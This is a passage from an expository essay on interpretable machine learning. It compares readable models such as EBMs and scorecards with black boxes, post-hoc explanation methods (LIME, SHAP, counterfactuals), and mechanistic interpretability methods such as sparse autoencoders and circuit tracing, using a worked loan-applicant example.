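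Research on pneumonia in the mid-1990s shows what people can catch by reading a model. Rich Caruana and other researchers compared ways of predicting which patients were likely to die, so that hospitals could admit them and treat the rest at home. Neural networks were the most accurate, but a rule-learning program found that patients with asthma had a lower risk than others. Caruana (2017) explained that the pattern was real. Doctors thought asthmatics with pneumonia were in great danger and often sent them to intensive care, and asthmatics also tended to seek help sooner. A hospital that relied on the prediction might have sent them home without the treatment that had been saving them. The neural network had probably learned the same pattern, so the team used logistic regression instead.

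Caruana, Koch and colleagues returned to pneumonia with additive models in *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (2015). These models also predicted a lower risk for patients with a history of chest pain or heart disease, a pattern the rule learner had missed. In AAAS's *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care*, Caruana reported that additive models seemed to be as accurate as neural networks on health-care problems and that analysts could edit out such patterns. Whether analysts should do so depends on how the model will be used. In *Friends Don't Let Friends Deploy Black Box Models* (2022), Caruana considered the unedited model good for a health insurer but wanted it repaired before doctors used it to choose treatments.

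Deleting a term may not remove its pattern, because other features can carry the same information. *Target leakage, not model class, explains reported accuracy in survey-based cardiovascular screening* (Bin Tareaf, Al-Rajab and colleagues, 2026) measured this with an EBM that identified survey respondents who had had a heart attack. At a single cut-off, the share of heart attacks it detected was on average 12.8 percentage points lower for women than for men. Setting every term that involved sex to zero left a gap of 4.3 points. Adding a separate constant for each sex reduced the gap to 1.0.

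Separate cut-offs for men and women worked about as well, for the EBM and a black box alike. The readable model let the researchers see how sex affected the predictions, but they did not need it to close the gap. Finding errors in a readable model also depends on the reader's knowledge. Doctors could recognise the asthma rule as dangerous because they knew that asthma makes pneumonia worse, but they might have accepted an equally misleading rule about a less familiar condition.

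### Why many good models may include a simple one

Rudin offers a mathematical reason to expect that accurate, readable models exist. The statistician Leo Breiman gave the name "Rashomon effect", after a film in which witnesses give different accounts of the same event, to cases where many different models fit the data almost equally well. Those models form the Rashomon set:

{ f in F : L(f) ≤ L(f*) + θ }.

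F is the class of models under consideration, L(f) is the loss of model f, f* is the best model in the class, and θ is the extra loss the analyst will tolerate.

Suppose the best weight for income in the loan scorecard is 0.4837, but every weight from 0.42 to 0.55 keeps the loss within the tolerance. The lender can then use 0.5. Any range at least 0.1 wide must contain a weight with one decimal place, but a range from 0.483 to 0.485 does not. The argument therefore works only if the set of good models is large and simple models are spread closely enough that one of them falls inside it. *On the Existence of Simpler Machine Learning Models* (2019) proves a general version, assuming that models in a simpler class can closely approximate those in the complex one.

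*A Path to Simpler Models Starts With Noise* (2023) explains why the set is often large. When outcomes depend partly on chance, a complex model can easily fit chance patterns in the training data. Analysts respond by choosing from a simpler class of models, and a larger share of that class performs nearly as well as its best model. Whether a borrower repays or a defendant reoffends depends on many events that are not in the data, so the theory fits the decisions Rudin cares about most.

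The proof does not guarantee that people can read the simpler model. *Leo Breiman, the Rashomon Effect, and the Occam Dilemma* (2025) illustrates "simpler" with a polynomial of lower degree, which could still have too many terms to follow. The proof also does not show how to find the model. Heile, McTavish and colleagues, including Rudin, note in *From Rashomon Theory to PRAXIS* (2026) that computing the whole set of good models takes immense memory and time even for small decision trees. Their program approximates the set much faster and usually recovers almost all of it. An expert can then choose the tree that makes the most sense. Rudin counts this choice as an advantage of having many good models, but having many also means that retraining can change the explanation.

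As a quick check, *Interpretable Machine Learning* (2021) suggests running several very different methods on the same data. If they perform about equally well, the Rashomon set is probably large, and a simple model may do as well as any of them.

### What readability costs on tables

Rudin calls it a myth that readable models must be less accurate, though many researchers assume they are. She criticises a chart from DARPA, the American military research agency, that showed accuracy falling smoothly as models became easier to explain but had no units and no data behind it. In 2018 the credit-scoring company FICO held a competition to explain black-box credit models. Readable models performed just as well as the black boxes, and an additive model by Rudin's team won a prize.

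Rudin adds that reading a model can make the next version more accurate. When she helped predict failures in New York's electrical grid, the methods differed by at most 1 percent on a fixed dataset. Accuracy improved more after the team read the models, corrected the data and dropped false assumptions. The comparisons below all use fixed datasets, so they don't measure this benefit.

Many of them report AUC, the probability that a model gives a higher score to a randomly chosen positive case than to a randomly chosen negative one. Suppose two borrowers who repaid scored 70 and 55, and two who defaulted scored 60 and 40. There are four ways to pair a borrower who repaid with one who defaulted. The model ranks every pair correctly except 55 and 60, so its AUC is 0.75. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1.

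Bin Tareaf and colleagues compared ten methods on 442,067 respondents to an American health survey and found almost no loss of accuracy from using an interpretable model. At first every method had an AUC of about 0.89, but two of the features, an earlier diagnosis of heart disease and a chest scan, were likely to be results of the heart attack the models were supposed to detect. Without those features, all ten methods scored between 0.8395 and 0.8440, with the EBM at 0.8430 and logistic regression at 0.8405. This is consistent with the Rashomon argument, by which a simple model should do well when such different methods agree so closely.

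Selbæk and Hammer (2026), in *Evaluating Explanation Methods by the Predictors They Induce*, found a larger gap. Black boxes averaged an AUC of 0.917, an additive model 0.900 and a linear model 0.883. The additive model misranks 100 of every thousand pairs and the black boxes 83, so it makes about a fifth more errors. Selbæk and Hammer attribute the gap to interactions between features, which their additive model could not represent. An EBM with terms for pairs of features might recover some of it. But 0.917 is an average over four kinds of black box, so the best one for each dataset could be further ahead. The classification datasets were also small, with at most 5,404 rows.

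Selbæk and Hammer also proved a result that supports Rudin's argument. If the features are independent, explaining a black box with one curve per feature omits exactly the interactions that an additive model omits. People who see only the curves therefore understand no more of the black box than an additive model could express, although the black box can still use the interactions to predict.

How much people give up for a readable model also depends on which kind they need. In *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (January 2026), Billa, Orlandi and colleagues tested nine readable methods on 137 datasets with numerical outcomes and seven on 79 datasets with yes-or-no outcomes. They count these as 16 methods, though four appear in both groups. They divided each dataset into four parts, trained on two, used the third to choose settings and tested on the fourth, rotating the parts. They limited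 ordinary decision trees to six levels so people could still read them.

For numerical outcomes, EBMs ranked first. Symbolic regression, which searches for a short formula, came next, along with additive neural networks and polynomial models. Ordinary linear models, decision trees and nearest-neighbour methods did worse. In direct comparisons, EBMs did not beat symbolic regression by a statistically significant margin, so a formula short enough to simulate could compete with a model that is only decomposable. For yes-or-no outcomes, EBMs had a slight lead, while naive Bayes, a simple probabilistic method, did poorly. The other methods were hard to rank.

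A program that searches for optimal sparse trees took about a hundred times as long to train as the standard method, and its trees were much smaller but slightly less accurate. Additive neural networks took longer than every other method except symbolic regression, which ran for its full limit of 300 seconds. The study compared only readable methods, so it doesn't measure how much performance they give up relative to black boxes.

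*XNNTAB* (Elhadri, Schlötterer and Seifert, 2025) compares readable models with black boxes, and the gap in performance varied widely between datasets. The measure was the F1 score, which is high only if a model finds most of the positive cases and raises few false alarms. On a set of 1,000 credit applications, logistic regression scored 0.701, close to the 0.716 of XGBoost, a black box that adds up many decision trees. A single decision tree scored 0.448 to XGBoost's 0.638 on a set of recorded gestures, and 0.844 to 0.942 on 581,012 records of forest cover.

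The columns in the forest data, such as elevation and slope, have clear meanings, so clear columns alone do not make a simple model sufficient. The amount of chance in the outcome probably matters too. Terrain largely determines which trees grow in a place, whereas a credit application contains much less information about whether the borrower will repay. The forest data also has half a million records, enough for a complex model to learn the details.

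*It's Just Not That Simple* (Bell et al., 2022) found no direct trade-off between accuracy and explainability on two public-policy problems. But it measured explainability by how well people understood each model, so it does not establish how much accuracy is lost when a model must have a readable form.

Rudin proposed that, for some high-stakes decisions, nobody should use a black box when a readable model performs equally well. Regulators would have to decide what "equally" means. Bin Tareaf and colleagues set a margin of 0.005 AUC in advance, and their EBM fell within it. The additive model in Selbæk and Hammer's study was 0.017 behind, so it would not have met that margin. Rudin's weaker proposal avoids the problem by requiring anyone who introduces a black box to report how accurate readable methods are on the same task.

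### Tabular foundation models

Black-box models for tabular data have improved since Rudin wrote. A tabular foundation model is a neural network trained in advance on many tables, often artificial ones. It takes a new table's labelled and unlabelled rows as input and predicts the missing labels without further training. *Interpretable by Design Tabular Prediction via In-Context Local Linear Learning* (Eisenberg, Berger and Lindenbaum, 2026) compared one such model, TabICLv2, with other methods on four collections of datasets, using at most 1,600 training rows from each. The table gives the average percentage of correct predictions.

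| Method | CC-18 (69 datasets) | TabArena-Lite (38) | TALENT (181) | BeyondArena (98) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TabICLv2, a foundation model | 87.2 | 88.0 | 83.0 | 83.9 |
| CatBoost, which adds up many trees | 84.9 | 86.6 | 79.9 | 82.4 |
| EBM | 84.0 | 86.5 | 77.9 | 82.5 |
| Logistic regression | 76.4 | 80.6 | 73.8 | 78.0 |

The EBM roughly matched CatBoost on two collections, was one or two points behind it on the others, and trailed the foundation model by 1.4 to 5.1 points. On 119 datasets with numerical outcomes, its typical error was about 25 percent larger than the foundation model's. The claim that readable models match the best black boxes was therefore easier to defend when the best black boxes were sums of trees. It still holds on some datasets. In the heart-attack survey, a foundation model led the EBM by only 0.001 AUC. The foundation model took 1,154 seconds to score 88,413 people,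 while the EBM took 0.1 seconds.

Eisenberg and colleagues tried to combine the two approaches. For each new case, their method uses TabICLv2, a foundation model, to find similar training cases and then fits a linear model that makes the prediction. The method came within 1.1 percentage points of TabICLv2 on average. A refused applicant could verify the sum that produced her score without learning why it used those weights, because they depend on the cases TabICLv2 selected and on its predictions, which the linear model was fitted to match. They warn that a feature with a weight of zero can still affect the result through those earlier steps.

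*Selecting Feature Interactions for Generalized Additive Models by Distilling Foundation Models* (2026) describes a method in which a foundation model helps choose which interactions an additive model should include. The additive model then predicts by itself, which keeps the black box out of the decision. Rudin does not object to using black boxes this way, to explore data before someone builds the final model.

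### Images and language

Rudin's case is strongest for tables whose columns are meaningful and whose outcomes depend partly on chance. Images lack such columns. A single pixel means almost nothing, so a short list of rules about pixels would be useless even if it were accurate.

For images, Rudin suggests building the explanation into the network. Her group's prototype networks learn typical parts of each class, such as the head or throat of a clay-coloured sparrow. To classify a new photograph, the network measures how closely its parts resemble these prototypes and adds up the weighted similarities. Rudin reports that these networks were about as accurate as the networks they were built from. The explanation is faithful because the similarities determine the answer, but only the last step is readable. A person can see that the network matched the bird's head to a sparrow's head, but the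 calculation of their similarity still passes through many opaque layers.

Language is harder still, because a word's meaning depends on the words around it and the models that handle language well have billions of parameters. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) applies Rudin's idea during training, by restricting which of the many equally good networks the training can produce. This might make a language model more decomposable by giving its parts clearer meanings, but a model of that size would still not be simulatable.

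## The view that decisions can be explained without opening the model

When no readable model predicts well enough, developers can keep a more accurate opaque model and explain its outputs without examining its internals. Many methods only require running the model on chosen inputs and recording the results, so they work equally well on a neural network, a sum of decision trees or a model whose owner keeps the weights secret. Supporters also argue that these methods give people information they can use. A rejected applicant wants to know whether to dispute the decision and what to change before applying again, and a description of a network's weights would not help with either.

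Explanations can also reveal errors that don't show up in test accuracy. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, trained a classifier to tell newsgroup posts about Christianity from posts about atheism. It was right on 94 percent of the test posts but on only 57.3 percent of websites about the same subjects. Explanations of its outputs showed that it relied on irrelevant words such as "Posting", which appeared in 22 percent of the training posts, almost all of them about atheism. A second version, trained without many of these words, did worse on the test posts (88.6 percent) but better on the websites (69.0 percent).

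### Fitting a simple model near one case

Ribeiro and colleagues called their method LIME, short for local interpretable model-agnostic explanations. To explain the output of a model f for one case x, the software makes thousands of altered copies of the case, runs each copy z through the model and fits a simple model g to the results. It looks for the g that minimises

Σ π(z) × (f(z) − g(z′))² + Ω(g).

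Here z′ is a simplified description of the copy, such as a list of the words it keeps. Copies of a text leave out some of its words, and copies of an image grey out patches. The weight π(z) = exp(−D(x, z)²/σ²) shrinks as the distance D between the copy and the original grows, and σ sets how fast it shrinks. Ω(g) penalizes complexity, which in practice limits g to a few features, and the weights of g are the explanation.

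In one test, Ribeiro and colleagues deliberately trained a bad image classifier on 20 photographs in which every wolf stood in snow and no husky did. They showed ten of its predictions to 27 graduate students who had studied machine learning. Ten students trusted the classifier, and 12 mentioned snow as something it might be using. After the students saw LIME's explanations of the same predictions, three trusted it and 25 mentioned snow.

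The choice of σ makes no difference for the plain scorecard, whose weights are the same everywhere. It matters once the lender adds the "strain" term described earlier, because an extra thousand dollars of income then adds 0.7 points to the applicant's score below an income of 70 thousand and 0.5 points above it. If LIME varies her income by only a few thousand dollars, it will report a weight of 0.7. If it varies her income widely, the weight will fall towards 0.5. Each weight is accurate for its range, but she needs to know the range to interpret it. In *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017) drew a score curve on which the choice of range determined whether increasing the input appeared to raise or lower the score.

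### Sharing the score among the inputs

Shapley values come from game theory, where they divide a team's winnings among its players. Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, used them to divide a model's output among its input features, under the name SHAP. The calculation starts from the average output, reveals the applicant's features one at a time and credits each feature with the change it causes. Because that change can depend on which features came before, the Shapley value is the average over all possible orders:

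φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! × (M − |S| − 1)! / M! ] × [ f(S ∪ {i}) − f(S) ].

M is the number of features, and the sum runs over every set S of features that leaves out feature i. f(S) is the expected output when only the features in S are known. The fraction is the share of orderings of the features in which exactly those in S come before i.

Suppose the lender's applicants have an average income of 70 thousand dollars, an average debt ratio of 30 percent and one late payment on average, and that the three features are independent. The average score is then 40 + 35 − 18 − 8 = 49. For a linear model with independent features the order makes no difference, and each Shapley value is the weight times the applicant's distance from the average:

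- income: 0.5 × (60 − 70) = −5
- debt ratio: −0.6 × (35 − 30) = −3
- late payments: −8 × (2 − 1) = −8

The values sum to −16, which is exactly the gap between 49 and her score of 33.

The order does matter with the strain term, which subtracts 0.4 × max(0, debt ratio − 0.5 × income). Suppose the lender fills in each unrevealed feature with its average, a common shortcut. An applicant with average features has no strain. Revealing only the refused applicant's income still gives 30 − 30 = 0, and revealing only her debt ratio gives 35 − 35 = 0. Revealing both gives a strain of 5, which lowers her score by two points. Whichever feature is revealed second is assigned the whole loss, so averaging over the orders assigns each feature a one-point loss. The values become −6, −4 and −8, and her score is 31.

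Lundberg and Lee proved that, among methods that explain an output as a sum of one number per feature, only Shapley values have three properties. Local accuracy means that the numbers add up to the difference between the output and the baseline. Missingness means that a missing feature gets zero. Consistency means that if the model changes so that a feature contributes at least as much as before, whatever the other features are, its number does not fall. LIME's usual weights do not guarantee all three, so Lundberg and Lee worked out weights that make a LIME-style regression produce Shapley values, and called the result KernelSHAP. The number of possible feature sets doubles with each added feature and passes a billion at 30, which makes exact calculation impractical, so the software usually works from a sample.

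The proof does not specify what the applicant should be compared with. If the lender compared her with approved applicants who averaged an income of 100 thousand, a debt ratio of 20 percent and no late payments, the baseline would be 78 and the values would be −20 for income, −9 for debt ratio and −16 for late payments. Income would replace late payments as the main reason for her low score. The same problem arises with images. Mittelstadt and colleagues point out that comparing a picture with a plain grey one makes its grey pixels appear to have no effect, while comparing it with a blurred copy makes the classifier appear to ignore colour.

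### Finding a change that would alter the decision

A counterfactual explanation describes a change in the facts that would have led to a different output, such as "If your income had been $94,000, we would have approved your loan." To find one, Wachter and colleagues keep the model fixed and search for a new set of facts x′ that solves

min over x′, max over λ: λ × (f(x′) − y′)² + d(x, x′).

The desired output is y′, and d measures how far the new facts are from the real ones. The software raises λ until the output is close enough to y′. The suggested d is the sum of the changes in all the features, each divided by that feature's median absolute deviation, the typical distance between a person's value and the median. A change then counts as large if it is large compared with how much people differ on that feature. The lender can check any counterfactual exactly by running the model on the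 changed facts.

The refused applicant would gain the 17 points she needs if her income were $94,000 or her debt ratio were 6 percent. Clearing both late payments would raise her score only to 49, one point short, even though late payments had the largest Shapley value. The Shapley values explain why she scored 16 points below the average, but not why she was refused, because the lender would also refuse an applicant with average features.

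The lender has to choose which counterfactual to give the applicant, and using a distance measure does not make that choice neutral. With a plain sum of squared changes, the nearest solution is an income of about $60,100, a debt ratio of 34.8 percent and −0.1 late payments, which is impossible. The lender could instead divide each change by the median absolute deviation for that feature and hold late payments fixed, since she cannot undo them. If the deviation is $20,000 for income and 10 percentage points for the debt ratio, the extra income counts as $34,000/$20,000 = 1.7 and the debt reduction as 28.3/10 = 2.8, so the software will recommend earning more. If the lender measures deviations in a group with more similar incomes, where the income deviation is $10,000, the income change counts as 3.4 and the software will recommend cutting debt.

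Wachter and colleagues had a similar problem with a small neural network that predicted law students' first-year grades from their race, entrance exam score and earlier grades. They looked for the changes that would give each student an average prediction. When they measured the size of the changes by plain squared distance, the results included fractional races and, once race was restricted to its two real values, grade averages of −1.6 and 8.4. With their preferred distance measure, only the exam score changed for three of the five students in their example. For the other two, who were Black, race also changed to white, which is evidence that the predictions depended on race. A counterfactual that leaves race unchanged doesn't show that a prediction was independent of race, because it includes only some of the facts on which a decision depends.

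Different programs also make different choices. *Manipulation Risks in Explainable AI* (2023) runs ten counterfactual algorithms on one person in an Australian credit dataset and gets widely varying results. *On the Definition and Detection of Cherry-Picking in Counterfactual Explanations* (2026) notes that such differences are especially likely when the methods optimise different measures of quality. Barocas, Selbst and Raghavan argue in *The Hidden Assumptions Behind Counterfactual Explanations and Principal Reasons* (2019) that the freedom to choose which features to highlight gives decision makers unchecked power. They add that a feature in a model often does not correspond to anything a person can do. The applicant cannot simply set her income to 94 thousand, and a new job that pays more might change other facts the lender uses.

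Giving her several counterfactuals would reduce the lender's power over her choices, but it would also reveal more of the model. If she learns that either $34,000 more income or 28.3 points less debt would be just enough, she can work out that a point of debt counts 1.2 times as much as $1,000 of income. Barocas and colleagues describe this as a tension between making explanations useful and keeping the model hidden.

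### Reasons to contest a decision or change it

Wachter and colleagues think that an explanation should help a person understand a decision, contest it or get a better one next time, and that none of these aims requires explaining the model's internal logic. Suppose the lender has recorded the applicant's income as 60 thousand dollars when it is 95 thousand. She learns from the counterfactual that a higher income could have changed the result, so she knows to check that entry. Without it, she might have to check everything the lender holds about her. If the only mistake is in the record of late payments, she learns that correcting it will not be enough to change the result. Because these benefits don't depend on what the law requires, Wachter and colleagues want organisations to give counterfactuals to anyone who asks, whether the decision was favourable or not.

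Research on everyday explanation gives this position some support. Mittelstadt and colleagues draw on Tim Miller's 2017 review of philosophy, psychology and cognitive science, which found that everyday explanations are contrastive. People ask why one thing happened instead of another, and a good answer cites a difference between the two cases. The applicant may want to know why the lender refused her but approved her neighbour, who has the same debt ratio, earns $64,000 and has never paid late. The neighbour scored 51, which is 18 points more than she did. Late payments account for 16 of those points, so they mostly answer her question, although clearing them would not have got her the loan.

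Everyday explanations are also selective. An event can have many causes, and people pick one or two that suit the listener's interests and tell her something new. A dishonest explainer can exploit this selectivity, and Mittelstadt and colleagues warn that a lender could choose explanations that discourage people from contesting its decisions. Everyday explanations are also social, since the listener can ask follow-up questions or object. Most software produces a list of numbers and cannot respond.

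The findings describe what people ask for and accept, which may differ from what they need. The philosopher David-Hillel Ruben doubts that every causal explanation is contrastive, and thinks that even if every one were, older theories could handle the contrast.

### When methods disagree about the same model

A developer who uses several methods to explain one model often gets conflicting answers. For *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (2022), Krishna, Han and colleagues interviewed 25 data scientists, 21 of whom had run into such conflicts at work. The researchers then compared six attribution methods on four datasets. For a neural network that used seven facts about criminal defendants, 10 of the 15 pairs of methods had a negative rank correlation for multiple defendants, meaning they tended to rank the features in opposite orders. On news articles, most pairs agreed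 on the identity and position of fewer than a tenth of the 11 most important words. On images, LIME and KernelSHAP agreed closely when both scored the same patches, but two methods that scored single pixels had a correlation of 0.001.

In a separate online study, Krishna and colleagues asked practitioners how they would resolve such conflicts. In 86 percent of responses, the practitioners either relied on an arbitrary rule, such as using a favourite method, or did not know what to do.

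*Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) offers the defence that disagreement is informative only if the methods are meant to compute the same quantity. The scorecard shows how well this defence works. The table gives three attributions for the refused applicant. Krishna and colleagues compared the methods in the first two rows, among others. "Slope" is the change in the score when a feature rises by one unit, and "slope × value" multiplies that change by the applicant's value for that feature.

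| Method | Income | Debt ratio | Late payments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slope | 0.5 | −0.6 | −8 |
| Slope × value | 30 | −21 | −16 |
| Shapley value | −5 | −3 | −8 |

Each row ranks the features differently by size. Income counts 30 points in her favour by one method and 5 points against her by another. All nine numbers are correct, so disagreement alone does not show that any of these methods is unfaithful. But an applicant who receives one row without being told what it measures could easily draw the wrong conclusion.

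Some disagreement comes from error or noise. Bin Tareaf and colleagues applied KernelSHAP and LIME to their explainable boosting machine, a readable model whose feature importances they could calculate exactly. They scored each method's ranking with Kendall's τ, which is 1 when every pair of features is in the right order and 0 when half are. KernelSHAP's score rose from 0.724 with 25 samples to 0.870 with 500. LIME's score levelled off at about 0.63 even with more samples, and its ten strongest features included only about six of the true ten. LIME may have scored lower partly because its local weights measure something different from the model's overall importances, but a user who wanted those importances would still have been misled.

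Patel (2026), in *When Feature Representation Changes Local Explanations*, kept the classifier fixed and replaced exact ages with age bands. KernelSHAP's score for age changed by more than its own random variation in all six test conditions. LIME's score did so in only two, partly because LIME was 2.5 to 4.6 times less consistent from run to run. The ranking of the features hardly changed, so the effect matters less to someone who needs only the most important features than to someone who relies on the exact scores.

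*XALIGN* (2026) found that LIME and two versions of SHAP sometimes disagreed about whether a feature value raised or lowered the model's output. It treats agreement among the methods as a practical sign that an explanation is robust, but agreement is weaker evidence when the methods share assumptions, as the two versions of SHAP do.

### Rebuilding the model's predictions from its explanations

Selbæk and Hammer proposed a more direct test in September 2026. If an explanation describes how a model uses its features, someone should be able to predict the model's outputs from it. To test SHAP, they collect Shapley values for many cases and plot each feature's Shapley values against the values of the feature itself, which gives one curve per feature. For a new case, they read off the height of each curve and add the heights and a constant. They fit nothing else, so the result depends on the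 explanation and not on a learning algorithm.

The scorecard passes. With the original averages, the Shapley values for income lie on the line 0.5 × (income − 70), and those for the other two features lie on similar lines. Adding an applicant's three values to 49 reproduces the score for every applicant.

Selbæk and Hammer tested how well explanations predicted a model's output, using 13 real datasets and four kinds of black box. They measured this with R², which is 1 for perfect predictions and 0 for predictions no better than the model's average output. SHAP scored 0.798 and LIME 0.540. Partial dependence and accumulated local effects, which draw a curve for each feature directly, scored 0.702 and 0.713. Every method fell below zero when they shuffled the heights along each curve, so the scores depend on what the explanations contain. LIME's score rose to 0.762 when they allowed each curve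 to be rescaled, which suggests that its curves had roughly the right shapes but made the effects too small.

SHAP's lead depended on correlations between the features. On artificial data with independent features, SHAP did slightly worse than partial dependence, as the paper's theory predicts. The ranking is therefore a guide to typical real-world tabular data and may not hold elsewhere.

They also checked whether other measures of explanation quality could tell an intact explanation from one they had deliberately damaged. Their own test identified the intact explanation 96.7 percent of the time, and an established measure called faithfulness correlation did so 98.0 percent of the time, a difference that was not statistically significant. Two measures that give higher scores to explanations concentrated on a few features were right only about a third of the time. Noise often makes one feature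 stand out, so these measures tended to score the damaged version higher.

The test has limits as a defence of post-hoc explanation. It adds up one curve per feature, so describing how features interact does not improve an explanation's score. It also uses explanations of many cases, which an auditor might have but a refused applicant would not. She could not rebuild the scorecard from −5, −3 and −8 alone. An explanation spread over forty features could also score well even if nobody could follow it.

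### Partial explanations with a stated purpose

Defenders can accept most of this evidence and reply that an explanation does not have to be complete to be useful. Mittelstadt and colleagues note that a cause can be one of several and still tell someone what they need to know for a particular purpose. They compare local approximations to Newtonian physics, which works well for everyday engineering but fails at very large and very small scales. An engineer who knows those limits can use it safely, but a layperson who mistakes a local approximation for an account of the whole model may be misled. This risk is also the core of Rudin's objection to imitations.

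The reply is convincing when the explanation matches the purpose. LIME's patches of snow were enough to show students that a classifier was unreliable, and the income figure is enough to tell the applicant whether a raise would get her the loan. Neither kind of explanation would show whether the lender treats men and women equally, and Wachter and colleagues say that counterfactuals cannot provide the statistical evidence for that. They also doubt that counterfactuals are ready for images, where changes too small for people to notice can alter a classifier's answer, so the nearest counterfactual to a photograph may look identical to it. Some attribution methods also provably cannot answer certain questions about a model, however carefully people use them.

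Stating a purpose also makes it possible to hold the lender to its explanation. If the lender writes that an income of $94,000 would have been enough, the applicant may spend years reaching it and then find that the lender has retrained the model and now requires $100,000. Wachter and colleagues suggest that lenders could agree by contract to approve anyone who meets the terms of a counterfactual within a set period.

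## The view that trained networks can be taken apart and understood

Counterfactuals and attributions show how a model's output varies with its input. They help little with cases unlike those already tried, because they leave out the calculations that determine the output. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability study those calculations. They think a trained network contains parts whose functions people can discover, even though nobody designed those parts. If they are right, a developer could recover decomposability after training, without losing accuracy, by working out what each part does.

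The hidden unit max(0, debt ratio − 0.5 × income) is the kind of part they hope to find. Someone examining the lender's network could tell from the unit's weights that it measures debt that is high relative to income, and could then check this by varying an applicant's income. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) surveys similar discoveries in real networks. In 2014 Zeiler and Fergus found that the early layers of an image classifier detected edges and the deeper ones more complex patterns. Other researchers later found units in text models that tracked quotation marks, brackets or the length of a line.

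### Why one neuron can respond to unrelated things

To find out what a unit, also called a neuron, does, a researcher can collect the inputs that activate it most strongly and look for what they have in common. This often fails because many neurons are polysemantic, meaning they respond to things with no obvious connection. The best-known example is a neuron in the image model InceptionV1 that responded both to cat faces and to the fronts of cars.

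The leading explanation is superposition. On this account, a network represents each concept as a direction, that is, a particular pattern of activation across many neurons. Directions can overlap, so a layer can represent more concepts than it has neurons, as long as few of those concepts occur together.

Suppose the lender's network also processes a letter from each applicant, and a layer of two neurons must record three facts. The numbers are the activations of the first and second neurons.

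- self-employed: (1, 0)
- moved house recently: (0, 1)
- has a guarantor: (0.6, 0.8)

Studied alone, the first neuron looks polysemantic because it responds to both self-employment and guarantors, which are unrelated. The two neurons together distinguish the three facts, as long as only one of the facts is true of each applicant.

### Rewriting activations as a few internal features

A sparse autoencoder is a second network that researchers train to undo this overlap. It takes the activations h of one layer, converts them into a longer list of internal features f, and rebuilds the activations from that list:

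f = φ(W₁h + b₁)

ĥ = W₂f + b₂

W₁ and W₂ are tables of weights, b₁ and b₂ are lists of constants, and φ is an activation function that sets most of the features to zero. In a simple version, training minimises

‖h − ĥ‖² + λ × (f₁ + f₂ + … + fₙ).

The first term is the error in rebuilding the activations, and the second is a penalty on active features.

For the lender's layer, the columns of W₂ could be the three directions above. The activations (0.6, 0.8) then have two exact descriptions: a guarantor at strength 1, or self-employment at 0.6 and a recent move at 0.8. The strengths sum to 1 in the first description and 1.4 in the second, so the penalty is lower for the guarantor description.

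With one set of weights that finds this answer, the autoencoder multiplies the two activations by each direction's two numbers, adds the products, multiplies the sum by 5, subtracts 4 and replaces negative results with zero. For (0.6, 0.8), the sums are 0.6, 0.8 and 1, so the features are 0, 0 and 1. If an applicant is both self-employed and newly moved, the activations are (1, 1) and the sums are 1, 1 and 1.4. The features are then 1, 1 and 3, so the autoencoder wrongly indicates a guarantor and rebuilds the activations as (2.8, 3.4). The method fails here because it depends on few features being active at once.

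The choice of λ determines how much detail the autoencoder keeps. Suppose the activations are (0, 0.1), a faint trace of a recent move. Ignoring the trace adds 0.1² = 0.01 to the error. Recording it adds 0.1λ to the penalty, which is 0.03 if λ is 0.3 and 0.005 if λ is 0.05. Training therefore favours dropping the trace when λ is 0.3 and keeping it when λ is 0.05. A higher λ gives people a shorter but less accurate list to read, much as a higher penalty makes CORELS choose a shorter rule list that makes more mistakes.

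In *Towards Monosemanticity*, Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023) used an autoencoder to extract many interpretable features from a one-layer language model. By mid-2024, according to Barez and colleagues, researchers were doing the same for models with billions of parameters. There are too many features to name by hand, so software usually labels each one by summarising the inputs that activate it.

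The error that remains can make a model's predictions much worse. Bushnaq (2024), in *Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform*, estimated the damage from replacing one layer's activations with an autoencoder's reconstruction of them. The language model usually predicted text no better than a model trained with less than a tenth, or even a hundredth, of the computing power. Leo Gao, an interpretability researcher at OpenAI, basically agreed, but also wanted to judge autoencoders by whether people could explain when each feature becomes active. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind thought it was difficult to convert the damage into computing power well.

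Barez and colleagues list other defects. Some features never become active, some duplicate each other, and some change when researchers retrain the autoencoder from a different random start. Autoencoders can also do well on common summary scores when applied to networks with random weights, which have learned nothing, so a good score is weak evidence that the features reflect what the network learned in training.

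### From features to circuits

An autoencoder shows which features are present at one point in a network but not how the network computed them. Transcoders help with this. In a typical language model, each block updates the activations h in two steps:

h′ = h + attention(h)

new h = h′ + MLP(h′)

Attention moves information between tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The MLP, or multilayer perceptron, is a network like the lender's that processes each token separately. A transcoder has the same form as a sparse autoencoder, but researchers train it to match the MLP's output instead of rebuilding its own input:

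W₂φ(W₁h′ + b₁) + b₂ ≈ MLP(h′).

The transcoder can therefore take the MLP's place in the model, which makes it a replacement network. Each block adds its results to a running total, so a feature in an early block can feed directly into a feature in a later one. If a researcher holds the attention pattern and any rescaling fixed, the size of this direct contribution is

(strength of the early feature) × (its column of W₂ · the later feature's row of W₁).

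The dot means multiplying matching numbers and adding the results. If the early feature has strength 2 and this sum is 0.4, the early feature adds 0.8 to the later feature's input. Researchers follow the largest contributions back from the output and call the resulting group of features and connections a circuit.

In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), Anthropic researchers studied how Claude 3.5 Haiku names the capital of the state containing Dallas. Features related to Dallas activated features related to Texas, which helped to produce "Austin". When the researchers replaced the Texas features with California ones, the model answered "Sacramento". The replacement is important because a network can contain information without using it. The lender's network might encode an applicant's sex as a by-product of other facts, and only changing that feature would show whether it affects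 her score.

Most circuits of this kind are circuits in a replacement network. Ladner and Althoff (2026), in *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability*, note that methods for tracing circuits in the original network do not yet work on the largest models. Researchers can make a replacement network's output match the original's exactly on a particular input by adding back whatever the replacement got wrong. But nobody has explained the part they added back, and Ladner and Althoff think such patches partly defeat the purpose of finding the true mechanism. Rudin's objection to imitations also applies, because an explanation based on a replacement network that sometimes differs from the original may be wrong about the original.

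### Training networks with few connections

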